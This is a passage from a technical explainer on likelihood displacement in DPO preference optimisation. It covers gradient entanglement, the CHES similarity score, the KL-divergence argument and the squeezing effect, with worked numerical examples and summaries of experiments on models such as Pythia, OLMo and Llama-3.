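Here $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ is the inner product of the two gradients and $\|g\|^2$ is the squared length of a gradient. The inner product appears in both lines, so the change in each completion's likelihood depends on the other's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement.

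Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, $C\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$. A squared length cannot be negative, so a small step never narrows the margin. What happens to the two log-likelihoods separately depends on the size of the inner product:

- If it is smaller than both squared lengths, the preferred completion gains and the dispreferred one loses.
- If it is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$ but smaller than $\|g^-\|^2$, both lose.
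- If it is larger than $\|g^-\|^2$ but smaller than $\|g^+\|^2$, both gain.

The preferred completion cannot become less likely while the dispreferred one becomes more likely, because the margin would then shrink. The invented numbers below illustrate the three cases, with changes in units of $C$.

| $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | Inner product | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
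|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The second row shows displacement, which can occur with only two parameters, for example when $g^+ = (2, 0)$ and $g^- = (2.5, 1.66)$. Increasing the first parameter would make both completions more likely, but it has a slightly larger effect on the dispreferred one. The DPO step is proportional to the difference, $(-0.5, -1.66)$, so it decreases the first parameter. Only that parameter affects the preferred completion's likelihood, which therefore falls.

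In this single-step model, both completions lose likelihood only if the dispreferred gradient is longer than the preferred gradient and points in a similar enough direction. The cosine of the angle between them must exceed the ratio of their lengths, $\|g^+\|/\|g^-\|$. The example meets this condition, with a cosine of 5/6 and a ratio of 2/3. If the gradients were equally long, the preferred completion could not lose likelihood.

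Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred gradient was often larger in their experiments. The softmax function may explain why. If a token has probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for one with probability 0.1. Less probable completions therefore tend to have larger gradients. SFT on the preferred completions would increase the imbalance, since it raises the probabilities of their tokens.

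Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derived the same relation for continuous training and checked it on four models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The two gradients typically had a positive inner product. In DPO and IPO runs on the smallest model, Pythia-410M, training repeatedly entered the region where the relation predicts that both likelihoods will fall, and both fell. The pattern was stronger in Pythia-2.8B, where the preferred likelihood fell over long stretches of training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preferred likelihood fell only gradually under DPO.

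Chen and colleagues saved computation by estimating the gradients from parameters near the model's output. On Mistral-7B, these estimates closely matched those from all trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues use the condition to explain the direction of training over many steps, and do not claim that it predicts each step. DPO and IPO give the two gradients equal weight, but some other losses weight them unequally, which changes the thresholds.

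A real update also combines many pairs, and each pair can change the likelihood of every other pair's completions. Razin and colleagues prove that additional pairs can make a preferred completion's likelihood fall further. This happens most obviously when the same completion is the dispreferred answer to another prompt, but it can also happen when the other pair's completions are quite different.

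Other pairs probably have more influence on a pair's likelihoods as training continues, because the pair's own weight in the update, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, shrinks as its margin grows. Sasaki and Sato added up this weight for each of 1,000 pairs while training GPT-2 Medium. The 10% of pairs with the highest totals accounted for 11% of the sum after one pass and 44% after 1,000 passes. Late changes in an easy pair's likelihoods may therefore be mostly side effects of updates for harder pairs.

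### Completions that differ in one token

The inner product depends on what the two completions have in common. Yuan and colleagues first consider completions of one token each, in a model where training changes only the unembeddings and leaves the hidden embedding $h$ fixed. If the model initially spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, including these two, then

$$\langle g^+, g^- \rangle = -\frac{1}{M}\|h\|^2, \qquad \|g^+\|^2 = \|g^-\|^2 = \frac{M-1}{M}\|h\|^2.$$

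The inner product is negative because probability assigned to one token is unavailable to the other. For any value of $M$, the preferred token becomes more likely and the dispreferred token less likely.

This result does not hold for ordinary training, which also changes the hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues observed displacement in three language models that they trained on a single prompt with one-token completions. The likelihood of the preferred completion can therefore fall even when both completions are single tokens.

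Yuan and colleagues then consider longer completions that are identical except for one word in the middle, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". Their theorem gives a different result for each part of the preferred completion:

- Before the differing token, nothing changes. The tokens and their contexts are the same in both completions, so the upward and downward updates cancel.
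- At the differing token, the log-likelihood rises.
- After the differing token, the log-likelihood of each token stays the same or falls.

For the differing position, let $p(a)$ be the probability of the preferred token and $p(b)$ that of the dispreferred one. The rise is proportional to

$$1 - p(a) + p(b),$$

which is never negative. (The main text of the paper has the signs of the last two terms reversed, but the proof in its appendix gives this form.) If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.3, the rise is 0.7.

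After the differing word, both completions contain the same token $t$, but in slightly different contexts. Let $p$ now be the model's distribution over next tokens in the preferred context and $q$ its distribution in the dispreferred one. The change in the log-probability of $t$ in the preferred completion is proportional to

$$q(t) - p(t) - \sum_k p(k)\,\big(q(k) - p(k)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The theorem assumes that the model is at least as sure of the shared token in the preferred context, so that $p(t) \geq q(t)$, and that no other token is more probable there than in the dispreferred context. Under this assumption the expression is never positive.

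Suppose the shared token has a probability of 0.9 in the preferred context and 0.7 in the dispreferred one, and a single alternative token has the remaining probability in each. DPO raises the shared token's score by 0.1 because it appears in the preferred completion, and lowers it by 0.3 because it appears in the dispreferred one. The reduction is larger because the token was less probable in the dispreferred context. Overall, the shared token's score falls by 0.2, the alternative's rises by 0.2, and the shared token's log-probability in the preferred context falls by 0.04.

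At that rate, 18 shared tokens after the differing word would outweigh the rise of 0.7. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2 instead, each token would lose 0.32, and three tokens would be enough. A longer shared ending makes the preferred completion as a whole more likely to lose likelihood, even though the model has learned to favour the right word.

The theorem relies on strong simplifications. It applies the combined update to the preferred context as if both contexts used the same scores. If each context had its own scores, the update for the dispreferred completion could not affect the preferred one after the differing word, and every token there would gain likelihood or stay the same. A real network falls between these two cases, because it computes different scores in the two contexts from the same parameters. The theorem also assumes that the model is surer of the shared tokens in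 the preferred context. If it were surer of them in the dispreferred context, they would gain likelihood in the preferred completion.

The result for the tokens before the difference is also idealised. Their gradients cancel, but the update for the differing word changes parameters that the earlier tokens also depend on. For completions that differ only in the last token, Yuan and colleagues show that the resulting fall in the earlier tokens' likelihood can outweigh the rise at the last token, and that this is more likely when the shared opening is long.

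Sasaki and Sato found some evidence of such cancellation in larger models. They examined $\beta(g^+ - g^-)$ for a representative pair in five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of its entries were near zero, compared with 4 to 20% for the gradient that SFT would use on the preferred completion alone. They attribute the difference to tokens that the two completions share. But the factor $\beta$ also shrinks every entry of the DPO vector, so cancellation may not explain the whole difference.

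### The sentiment test

To test the token-level account, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to label short statements such as "1 week to my Birthday!" as positive or negative. The preferred completion gave the correct label and the dispreferred one gave the opposite label. They applied SFT, then ran DPO on datasets that differed only in the wording of the completions.

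| Dataset | Preferred completion for a positive statement | Preferred log-likelihood during DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Rose |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | Fell |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further |

The labels carried the same information in each dataset, so adding the same words to both completions made the likelihood fall instead of rise. The gradients changed as the theory predicts. The cosine between them soon became negative in the single-token dataset and stayed negative. It was positive with the short suffix and higher with the long one.

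In a fourth dataset, the completions had shared words before and after the label, as in "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." The researchers compared the gradients token by token for one pair. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those for matching shared tokens had much higher cosine similarities, in some cases close to 1.

In both suffix datasets, the preferred completion lost likelihood even though the inner product stayed below the threshold at which, according to the theory, this should start to happen. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. Another possible reason is that the formula covers only one pair at a time. In these datasets, the preferred completion for every positive statement is the dispreferred completion for every negative one, so updates for other pairs could push it down.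 Conflicting pairs alone cannot explain the fall, however, because the preferred likelihood rose in the single-token dataset, which had the same structure. The test supports the claim that shared endings make displacement worse, but it does not confirm the exact condition under which the preferred completion loses likelihood.

### The average fall for samples from the reference model

A second explanation considers the model's whole distribution over completions instead of individual pairs. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, ask what happens to completions that the reference model itself would write. If one samples completions from the reference model, their average change in log-likelihood under the trained policy is

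$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Any policy that differs from the reference model therefore gives the reference model's own samples a lower log-likelihood on average than the reference does, even if the policy writes better answers.

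Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, from best to worst, and training changes their probabilities as follows.

| Answer | Reference | Trained policy | Change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.336 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.405 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 |

The policy has clearly improved, but the average change in log-likelihood, weighted by the reference probabilities, is $0.5 \times 0.336 - 0.3 \times 0.405 - 0.2 \times 0.693 = -0.092$. The average log-likelihood falls even though the best answer becomes more likely, because the same change in probability changes the logarithm more for an unlikely answer than for a likely one.

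The formula applies to samples from the reference model, but preferred completions may come from elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues connect the two by noting that SFT is commonly run on the preferred completions before DPO. If SFT makes the reference model reproduce the distribution of preferred completions, then those completions are effectively samples from the reference model, and their average log-likelihood must fall once the policy changes.

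They compared runs with and without this SFT stage, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the TL;DR summaries. With SFT, the log-likelihoods of both completions fell relative to the reference model while the margin grew. Without it, the log-likelihoods of the preferred completions stayed above their starting level, and the overall average showed little trend. This result is consistent with the argument, although SFT could also cause displacement by changing the gradients.

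The argument is weaker when the preferred completions are a selected sample. Suppose we draw two answers from the reference model in the table and label the better one as preferred. The preferred answer is then the best one 75% of the time, the middle one 21% and the worst one 4%. Its log-likelihood changes by $0.75 \times 0.336 - 0.21 \times 0.405 - 0.04 \times 0.693 = +0.139$ on average, while that of the dispreferred answer changes by −0.324. The average over both is still −0.092, consistent with the formula, but most of the gains go to preferred answers because of the selection.

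For such on-policy pairs, the formula gives a more exact condition. The average changes for the preferred and dispreferred completions add up to $-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, and their difference is the average margin. The preferred completions therefore change by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

on average. They lose likelihood only if the KL divergence exceeds half the average margin. In the example the average margin is 0.463, half of which is 0.232, well above the divergence of 0.092.

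Even this condition holds only for averages over all the pairs the reference model could produce. A training set contains a tiny fraction of these pairs, and a model can raise the likelihood of the completions in it while the average over all possible completions falls. The condition does not apply to off-policy pairs, because the reference model may rarely write anything like either completion.

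The formula also explains little about the first steps of training. DPO usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, where the KL divergence is zero. For small parameter changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change. The effect of gradient entanglement is proportional to the change and can lower the likelihood of a particular preferred completion from the first step.

Several experiments show that displacement does not require SFT on the preferred completions. Yuan and colleagues started from the public instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B without further SFT, and DPO still lowered both log-likelihoods. Razin and colleagues found displacement in base models that had not undergone SFT. In the GPT-2 Medium experiment, Sasaki and Sato used the original pretrained model as both the starting point and the reference, so SFT on preferred completions cannot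 have caused the fall from −247.2 to −308.3.

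## Why similar completions cause the largest falls

Likelihood displacement can occur even if the preferred and dispreferred completions share no words. In the simplest setting Razin and colleagues found, the model trains on one prompt with one-token answers, and the preferred answer still loses likelihood. Their theory attributes this loss to the similarity between the model's representations of the two completions. They derived a score from the theory and used it to find the pairs in an ordinary preference dataset whose preferred completions lose the most likelihood.

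### One prompt with one-token answers

The prompts ask the model whether it would make a certain statement. One example from Razin and colleagues is that doing bad things is sometimes necessary to achieve important goals. The models were OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with roughly 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters. Each model first went through one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, with a one-word answer picked at random for every prompt. The answer was No, Never, Maybe or Perhaps if the model should reject the statement, and Yes, Yeah, Sure, Certainly or Absolutely otherwise.

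The researchers then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. They did this ten times for each pair, with different prompts, and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step. At least five runs remained in each case. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over these runs.

| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Fall in preferred probability | Similar tokens that rose | Other tokens that rose |
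|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variant of "no" | Yes and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no" | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

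When the preferred and dispreferred tokens were opposites, probability moved to tokens that differ from the preferred one only in capitalisation or a leading space, so the answer stayed the same. When the two had similar meanings, some of it moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. For example, five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never raised the probability of Yes by 0.40 on average, and Yes was among the three tokens with the largest gains in all eight remaining runs.

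These shifts to the opposite answer did not last. By step 25, almost all of OLMo-1B's probability had moved to two variants of "no", which still had most of it at step 100. In Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, each listed token with a different meaning was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in only one or two runs at step 5, and in none at step 100.

Razin and colleagues count any fall in the preferred token's probability as displacement if the loss went down over the same steps, so the token can still end training more likely than it began. This happened in four of the six settings over the 100 steps. Llama-3-8B's probability for Sure, for instance, fell temporarily from 0.98 to 0.39 but ended 0.86 above its starting value. By the stricter comparison of start and end, only OLMo-1B's No and Llama-3-8B's Yes could qualify as displacement.

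The result varies with the set-up. Without the SFT stage, Llama-3-8B's probability for Yes still fell from 0.94 to 0.10, but the probability of tokens with a different meaning rose only in Gemma-2B. With IPO instead of DPO, OLMo-1B's probability for No again fell to 0.01 while Yes and Sure rose, but in three of the six settings the preferred token's probability fell by no more than 0.04. IPO needed a learning rate ten times lower to keep training stable, which may explain some of the smaller falls.

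Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets or overlapping tokens. Displacement still occurs in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair with no shared tokens, where none of these explanations applies, so the cause must lie in how the model represents the two tokens.

### How an update moves the hidden embedding

In a real network, the model computes the hidden embedding $h$ from the prompt using the parameters of many layers. Razin and colleagues simplify this by treating $h$ as a parameter that training adjusts directly.

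Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, $w_z$ that of any other token $z$, and $p_+$, $p_-$ and $p_z$ their current probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-likelihood with respect to $h$ is the token's own unembedding minus the average of all unembeddings, weighted by probability. DPO subtracts the dispreferred gradient from the preferred one, so the average cancels and $h$ moves along the difference

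$$w_+ - w_-.$$

This movement changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, by an amount proportional to the dot product of its unembedding with $w_+ - w_-$. A token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the weighted average. For the preferred token, the log-likelihood therefore changes at a rate proportional to

$$(1-p_+)\|w_+\|^2 + p_-\|w_-\|^2 - (1-p_+ + p_-)\langle w_+, w_-\rangle - \sum_z p_z \langle w_z,\, w_+ - w_-\rangle,$$

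where the sum runs over all tokens outside the pair. The two squared lengths can only raise the likelihood. The inner product $\langle w_+, w_-\rangle$ lowers it if the two unembeddings point in similar directions. The sum lowers it if other probable tokens lie in the direction in which $h$ is moving.

A made-up vocabulary of three tokens shows how the preferred token can lose probability. Suppose training changes only the hidden state $h$ and leaves the unembeddings fixed. The preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's is $(1,0) - (1,-1) = (0,1)$.

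| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in score | Change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Dispreferred | (1, −1) | 0.05 | −1 | −1.15 |
| Third token | (−1, 1) | 0.20 | +1 | +0.85 |

The average change in score is $0.75 \times 0 - 0.05 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.15$. Subtracting it from each token's change in score gives the last column. In the formula, the squared lengths contribute $0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35$. Subtracting 0.30 for the inner product and 0.20 for the third token again gives −0.15. The margin grows by 1, so the DPO loss falls even though the preferred token becomes less likely.

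A small rate of loss can add up if the direction stays the same. The next table follows $h$ as it moves along $(0,1)$.

| Distance moved | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third token | Gain in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.003 | 0.66 | 2 |

The dispreferred token had little probability to lose, so nearly all of the third token's gain comes from the preferred token. The third token's unembedding also points partly away from the preferred token's, with an inner product of −1. The direction of an unembedding often encodes meaning, so such a token could well mean the opposite of the preferred one.

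This may explain why Yes can become more likely when a model learns to prefer No to Never. Whatever No and Never have in common, such as negation, largely cancels in the difference between their unembeddings. That leaves the features that distinguish No from Never, and Yes may share some of them, since Yes and No are both ordinary answers to this kind of question.

Razin and colleagues checked this account by splitting $w_+ - w_-$ into a part along $w_+$ and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was longer in all six settings. For No and Never, it had length 2.26 in OLMo-1B and 3.14 in Gemma-2B, while the part along $w_+$ had length 1.62 and 0.16. This check is weak, because two unrelated vectors of equal length would also give two equal parts. The lengths also don't predict how far the preferred token's likelihood falls. The imbalance was greatest for No and Never in Gemma-2B,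 the setting with the smallest fall in the first table.

Similar unembeddings have a short difference, so a given gain in margin has larger side effects. If the difference is half as long, $h$ must move twice as far for the same gain, which doubles the effect on a third token at the same angle to that direction. DPO also reduces a pair's weight only as its margin grows, so a pair that is hard to separate keeps its weight for longer. Greater similarity does not always do more damage, however. If the two unembeddings are identical, their difference is zero and the update does nothing.

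### When the output layer learns as well

The single-token experiment does not contradict the theorem of Yuan and colleagues, in which a single preferred token gains likelihood, because the theorem assumes that $h$ is fixed and only the unembeddings change. DPO then adds a multiple of $h$ to the preferred token's unembedding and subtracts the same multiple from the dispreferred token's. The preferred token's score rises, the dispreferred token's falls and all others stay the same, so the preferred token must gain probability.

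Razin and colleagues prove the result for any starting probabilities, for a single prompt and pair. The preferred log-likelihood rises at a rate proportional to

$$(1 - p_+ + p_-)\,\|h\|^2,$$

which is never negative.

If both parts learn, the two effects add up. In the three-token example, the probabilities and unembeddings determine the hidden embedding, which is about $(2.01, 2.71)$ and has a squared length of 11.4. The table gives the rates of change in log-likelihood if both parts have the same learning rate.

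| Token | From the hidden embedding | From the output layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −0.15 | +3.42 | +3.27 |
| Dispreferred | −1.15 | −19.37 | −20.52 |
| Third token | +0.85 | −7.98 | −7.13 |

The preferred token now gains likelihood, and the third token loses it. For the preferred token to lose likelihood, the effect through the hidden embedding would have to be about 23 times as strong relative to the effect through the output layer. The example shows how displacement can arise, but not, by itself, that it will occur in a model in which every part is trained.

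In a real network, the relative sizes of the two effects may be very different from those in the table. A training step changes the parameters of every layer below the output, and together these changes can move $h$ much further than a direct update would, and in a somewhat different direction. The experiments also used RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, which could change the relative sizes too.

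The example shows the same competition when described in terms of gradient entanglement. The parts of the two gradients that concern $h$ have an inner product of 0.33, which exceeds the squared length of the preferred completion's part, 0.18. The parts that concern the output layer have a negative inner product.

In experiments on real networks, displacement has occurred with some one-token answers but not others. The preferred token's probability fell at some point in Razin and colleagues' runs, but rose in the single-token version of the sentiment test.

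### From single tokens to the CHES score

In longer completions, updates to the output layer can also lower the likelihood of the preferred completion. The model uses the same unembeddings at every position, so an update for one position changes the scores at all the others. The effect is proportional to the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the two positions. If the model represents two contexts similarly, lowering a token's score in one also strongly lowers its score in the other.

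Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred completion, and $h^-_{k'}$ the corresponding one for the dispreferred completion. For a pair whose first tokens differ, the rate of change in the preferred log-likelihood includes

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} a^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} a^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle,$$

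in addition to the single-token terms for the unembeddings of the first tokens. The coefficients $a^+$ and $a^-$ depend on the model's predictions. If one position has the token $s$ and predicted distribution $p$, and the other has the token $t$ and predicted distribution $q$, the coefficient is

$$\mathbb{1}[s=t] - q(s) - p(t) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[s=t]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Its value lies between −2 and 2.

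The formula applies to the earlier example, in which a shared token follows a differing word. The model gave that token a probability of 0.9 in the preferred context and 0.7 in the dispreferred one, with only one alternative token in each. The coefficient is 0.06 between the two contexts and 0.02 between the preferred context and itself. If all the inner products equal 1, the log-likelihood changes by $0.02 - 0.06 = -0.04$, the same fall as before.

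Calculating every coefficient for every pair of positions would be laborious. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69% of them were positive on average, across three models and two datasets. They therefore set all the coefficients $a^+$ and $a^-$ to one and reversed the sign, so that a higher value predicts a larger fall. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

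Summing the hidden embeddings of each completion gives two vectors. The score is their inner product minus the squared length of the preferred completion's vector. If the preferred vector is $(3,1)$ and the dispreferred vector is $(4,2)$, the score is $14 - 10 = 4$. If the dispreferred vector is $(1,2)$ instead, the score is $5 - 10 = -5$. The score depends on the model as well as the text, and computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset, without any training.

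Setting the coefficients to one discards their signs and sizes. Almost a third of them may then have the wrong sign. A token that the model predicts with near certainty has coefficients close to zero, yet it counts as much as any other token in the score. In the shared-token example, replacing 0.06 and 0.02 with 1 and 1 gives a contribution of zero, so the score doesn't reflect the fall. The justification for using the score therefore depends on how well it predicts displacement in practice.

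### Testing the score on 512 pairs at a time

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank 5,000 randomly selected pairs from UltraFeedback and up to 9,691 pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preference labels. For each model, they took the 512 pairs with the lowest scores, the 512 with the highest, and 512 around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each subset for one pass of DPO, about 16 steps, and measured how the average log-likelihood of that subset's preferred completions changed.

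For every model trained on UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always had lower preferred likelihoods after training, relative to the start. The highest-scoring pairs showed severe displacement, while the preferred completions in the lowest-scoring pairs became more likely. For a single model, the probability of five subsets falling into the predicted order by chance is 1 in 120. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

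The researchers repeated the test with two simpler measures of similarity. One was the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one completion into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the end of the two completions. Neither measure predicted displacement, as preferred completions gained likelihood in almost all the subsets the researchers chose with these measures, and the few falls were small.

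Edit distance may have failed on UltraFeedback because the completions come from several different models and probably have few long passages in common. Small differences in edit distance may therefore be a poor guide to how similarly the model represents them. In the sentiment test, where shared words made displacement worse, the completions were identical apart from one word. The hidden embedding at the end of a completion also leaves out most of the positions that contribute to the update.

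### The role of completion length

The CHES score may work partly because it reflects differences in length. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred completion was often longer than the preferred one, and in low-scoring pairs it was often shorter. Razin and colleagues say this happens because hidden embeddings tend to point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different completions were positive. A longer dispreferred completion therefore adds more positive terms to the score.

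In the extreme case, all hidden embeddings would be the same vector of length 1. For a preferred completion of $n$ tokens and a dispreferred one of $m$, the score would be

$$nm - n^2 = n(m-n).$$

The score would then depend only on the lengths of the completions. It would be 5,000 with 100 preferred and 150 dispreferred tokens, and −7,500 with the lengths swapped.

Length could also have a real effect on displacement. A longer dispreferred completion contributes more terms to its gradient, so that gradient can more easily outweigh the preferred completion's. The test also summed log-likelihoods over tokens, so long preferred completions had more room to gain in the low-scoring subsets. The alternative measures did not include the difference in length, so it is unclear how much the hidden embeddings add to a simple count of tokens.

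Razin and colleagues did define a length-corrected version of the score, which divides the inner product by $|y^+||y^-|$ and the squared length by $|y^+|^2$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a completion. In the extreme case above, this version is always zero. They used it to filter the data when training models to refuse unsafe requests, but the percentile test used the uncorrected score. They left open whether filtering by either version improves answers to ordinary instructions. The percentile test shows which pairs lose likelihood but did not measure win rate.

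### Limits of the theory

The theorems describe gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, and give the direction in which the likelihood changes at one moment. They do not predict the likelihood after many steps, because the probabilities, unembeddings and hidden embeddings all change during training. In the single-token runs, the preferred token often rose in probability before it fell, and the tokens that replaced it changed between steps 5 and 25.

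Treating hidden embeddings as free parameters also leaves out the effect of shared lower layers. In the theory, each context has its own embedding, and contexts affect one another only through the output layer. In a real network, they also share all the lower layers, so an update that moves the hidden embedding of one context will usually move those of others.

The CHES score comes from a theorem about training on a single pair. Razin and colleagues extend the analysis to several pairs only for one-token completions. Suppose a model trains on a pair for the prompt $x$, with preferred token $y^+$, and on another pair for a different prompt, with preferred token $\tilde y^+$ and dispreferred token $\tilde y^-$. The other pair changes the log-likelihood of $y^+$ in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, multiplied by

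$$\mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + \pi_\theta(\tilde y^- \mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde y^+ \mid x).$$

In all three models, the inner products between the prompts in the single-token experiment were positive, so a negative multiplier means that $y^+$ becomes less likely. Suppose $y^+$ is No, and the other pair prefers Yes to Sure. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.3 and Sure 0.1 on the prompt $x$, the multiplier is −0.2, and training on the other pair makes No less likely even though No isn't in that pair. An individual pair's score leaves out such effects, but they were present in the percentile test because each model trained on 512 pairs at once.

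For one-token completions, the theory also shows that the tokens whose unembeddings align best with $w_+ - w_-$ gain the most. For whole completions, the formula for a third completion has coefficients similar to $a^+$ and $a^-$, but their typical signs are unknown, so the theory does not predict whether the lost probability will go to a good answer or a bad one.

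## Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that much of the probability that both completions lose goes to the tokens that were already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an unlikely token, the most likely token gains probability, mostly from tokens the update did not target.

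### Pushing down one token

Take one position in a completion, and let $z_i$ be the model's score for token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The log-probability of the dispreferred token $m$ is

$$\log p_m = z_m - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

It rises at a rate of $1-p_m$ as the token's own score rises, and falls at a rate of $p_i$ as the score of another token $i$ rises. A gradient step of size $s$ that lowers $\log p_m$ therefore changes the scores by

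$$\delta z_m = -s\,(1-p_m), \qquad \delta z_i = s\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i.$$

Every other score rises in proportion to its token's current probability. The table shows the effect of a step of size 1 against the last of four tokens.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Change in score | +0.80 | +0.12 | +0.07 | −0.99 |
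| Probability after | 0.893 | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

The second token loses nearly half its probability, although its score went up and the update did not target it. The first token gains 0.093. Only 0.008 of this comes from the last token, which started with little probability, and the rest comes from the second and third.

The last token's probability falls if its own score falls or if the sum in the softmax denominator grows. Raising the most likely token's score increases that sum most effectively, so the gradient raises that score the most. Lowering only the last token's score would not cause squeezing, because a cut of 1 would multiply each of the other three probabilities by the same factor, about 1.006.

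For a small step, another token gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_m.$$

The right-hand side is 0.65 in the example, so only the first token gains probability. If all tokens are equally likely, the right-hand side is zero and all except the dispreferred one gain equally. So squeezing is strongest when the distribution is peaked and the dispreferred token is unlikely. Ren and Sutherland prove that the most likely token other than the dispreferred one gains probability under any distribution.

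They also simulated a single step with 50 classes, with most of the probability on classes 5 to 11. A push against class 11, the most likely class, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. An equally strong push against class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, made class 11 much more likely and every other class less likely.

### When the upward push cancels the squeeze

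Whenever DPO pushes one completion down, it pushes another up. The upward push on a preferred token is the reverse of the downward one, so it raises that token's score by $1-p$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. If the preferred and dispreferred tokens follow the same context, the two pushes have equal weight. If the model can also set each score freely, the pushes cancel everywhere except at those two tokens, where the preferred score rises by $s$ and the dispreferred one falls by $s$. The next table applies different updates to the four-token example.

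| Update | First token | Second token | Third token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Last token down | 0.893 | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| Second token up, last token down | 0.667 | 0.272 | 0.058 | 0.003 |
| First token down | 0.748 | 0.155 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

When the second token is the preferred one, its probability more than doubles and the first token's probability falls. The theorems that assume a fixed hidden embedding describe this case, in which a single preferred token always gains probability.

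The cancellation ends soon after two completions diverge. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the example of one answer that begins "I think" and another that begins "I don't believe". The contexts are the same up to the first differing word. After that, the upward pushes act in the contexts of one answer and the downward pushes in the contexts of the other, so they no longer offset each other.

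This squeezes the distributions along the dispreferred completion. The preferred completion is affected only because a model computes its scores in all contexts from shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland write the change at an observed position $o$, after an update on one position from each completion, as

$$\text{change in } \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\,A_o\left(K_{o,+}\,G_+ - K_{o,-}\,G_-\right).$$

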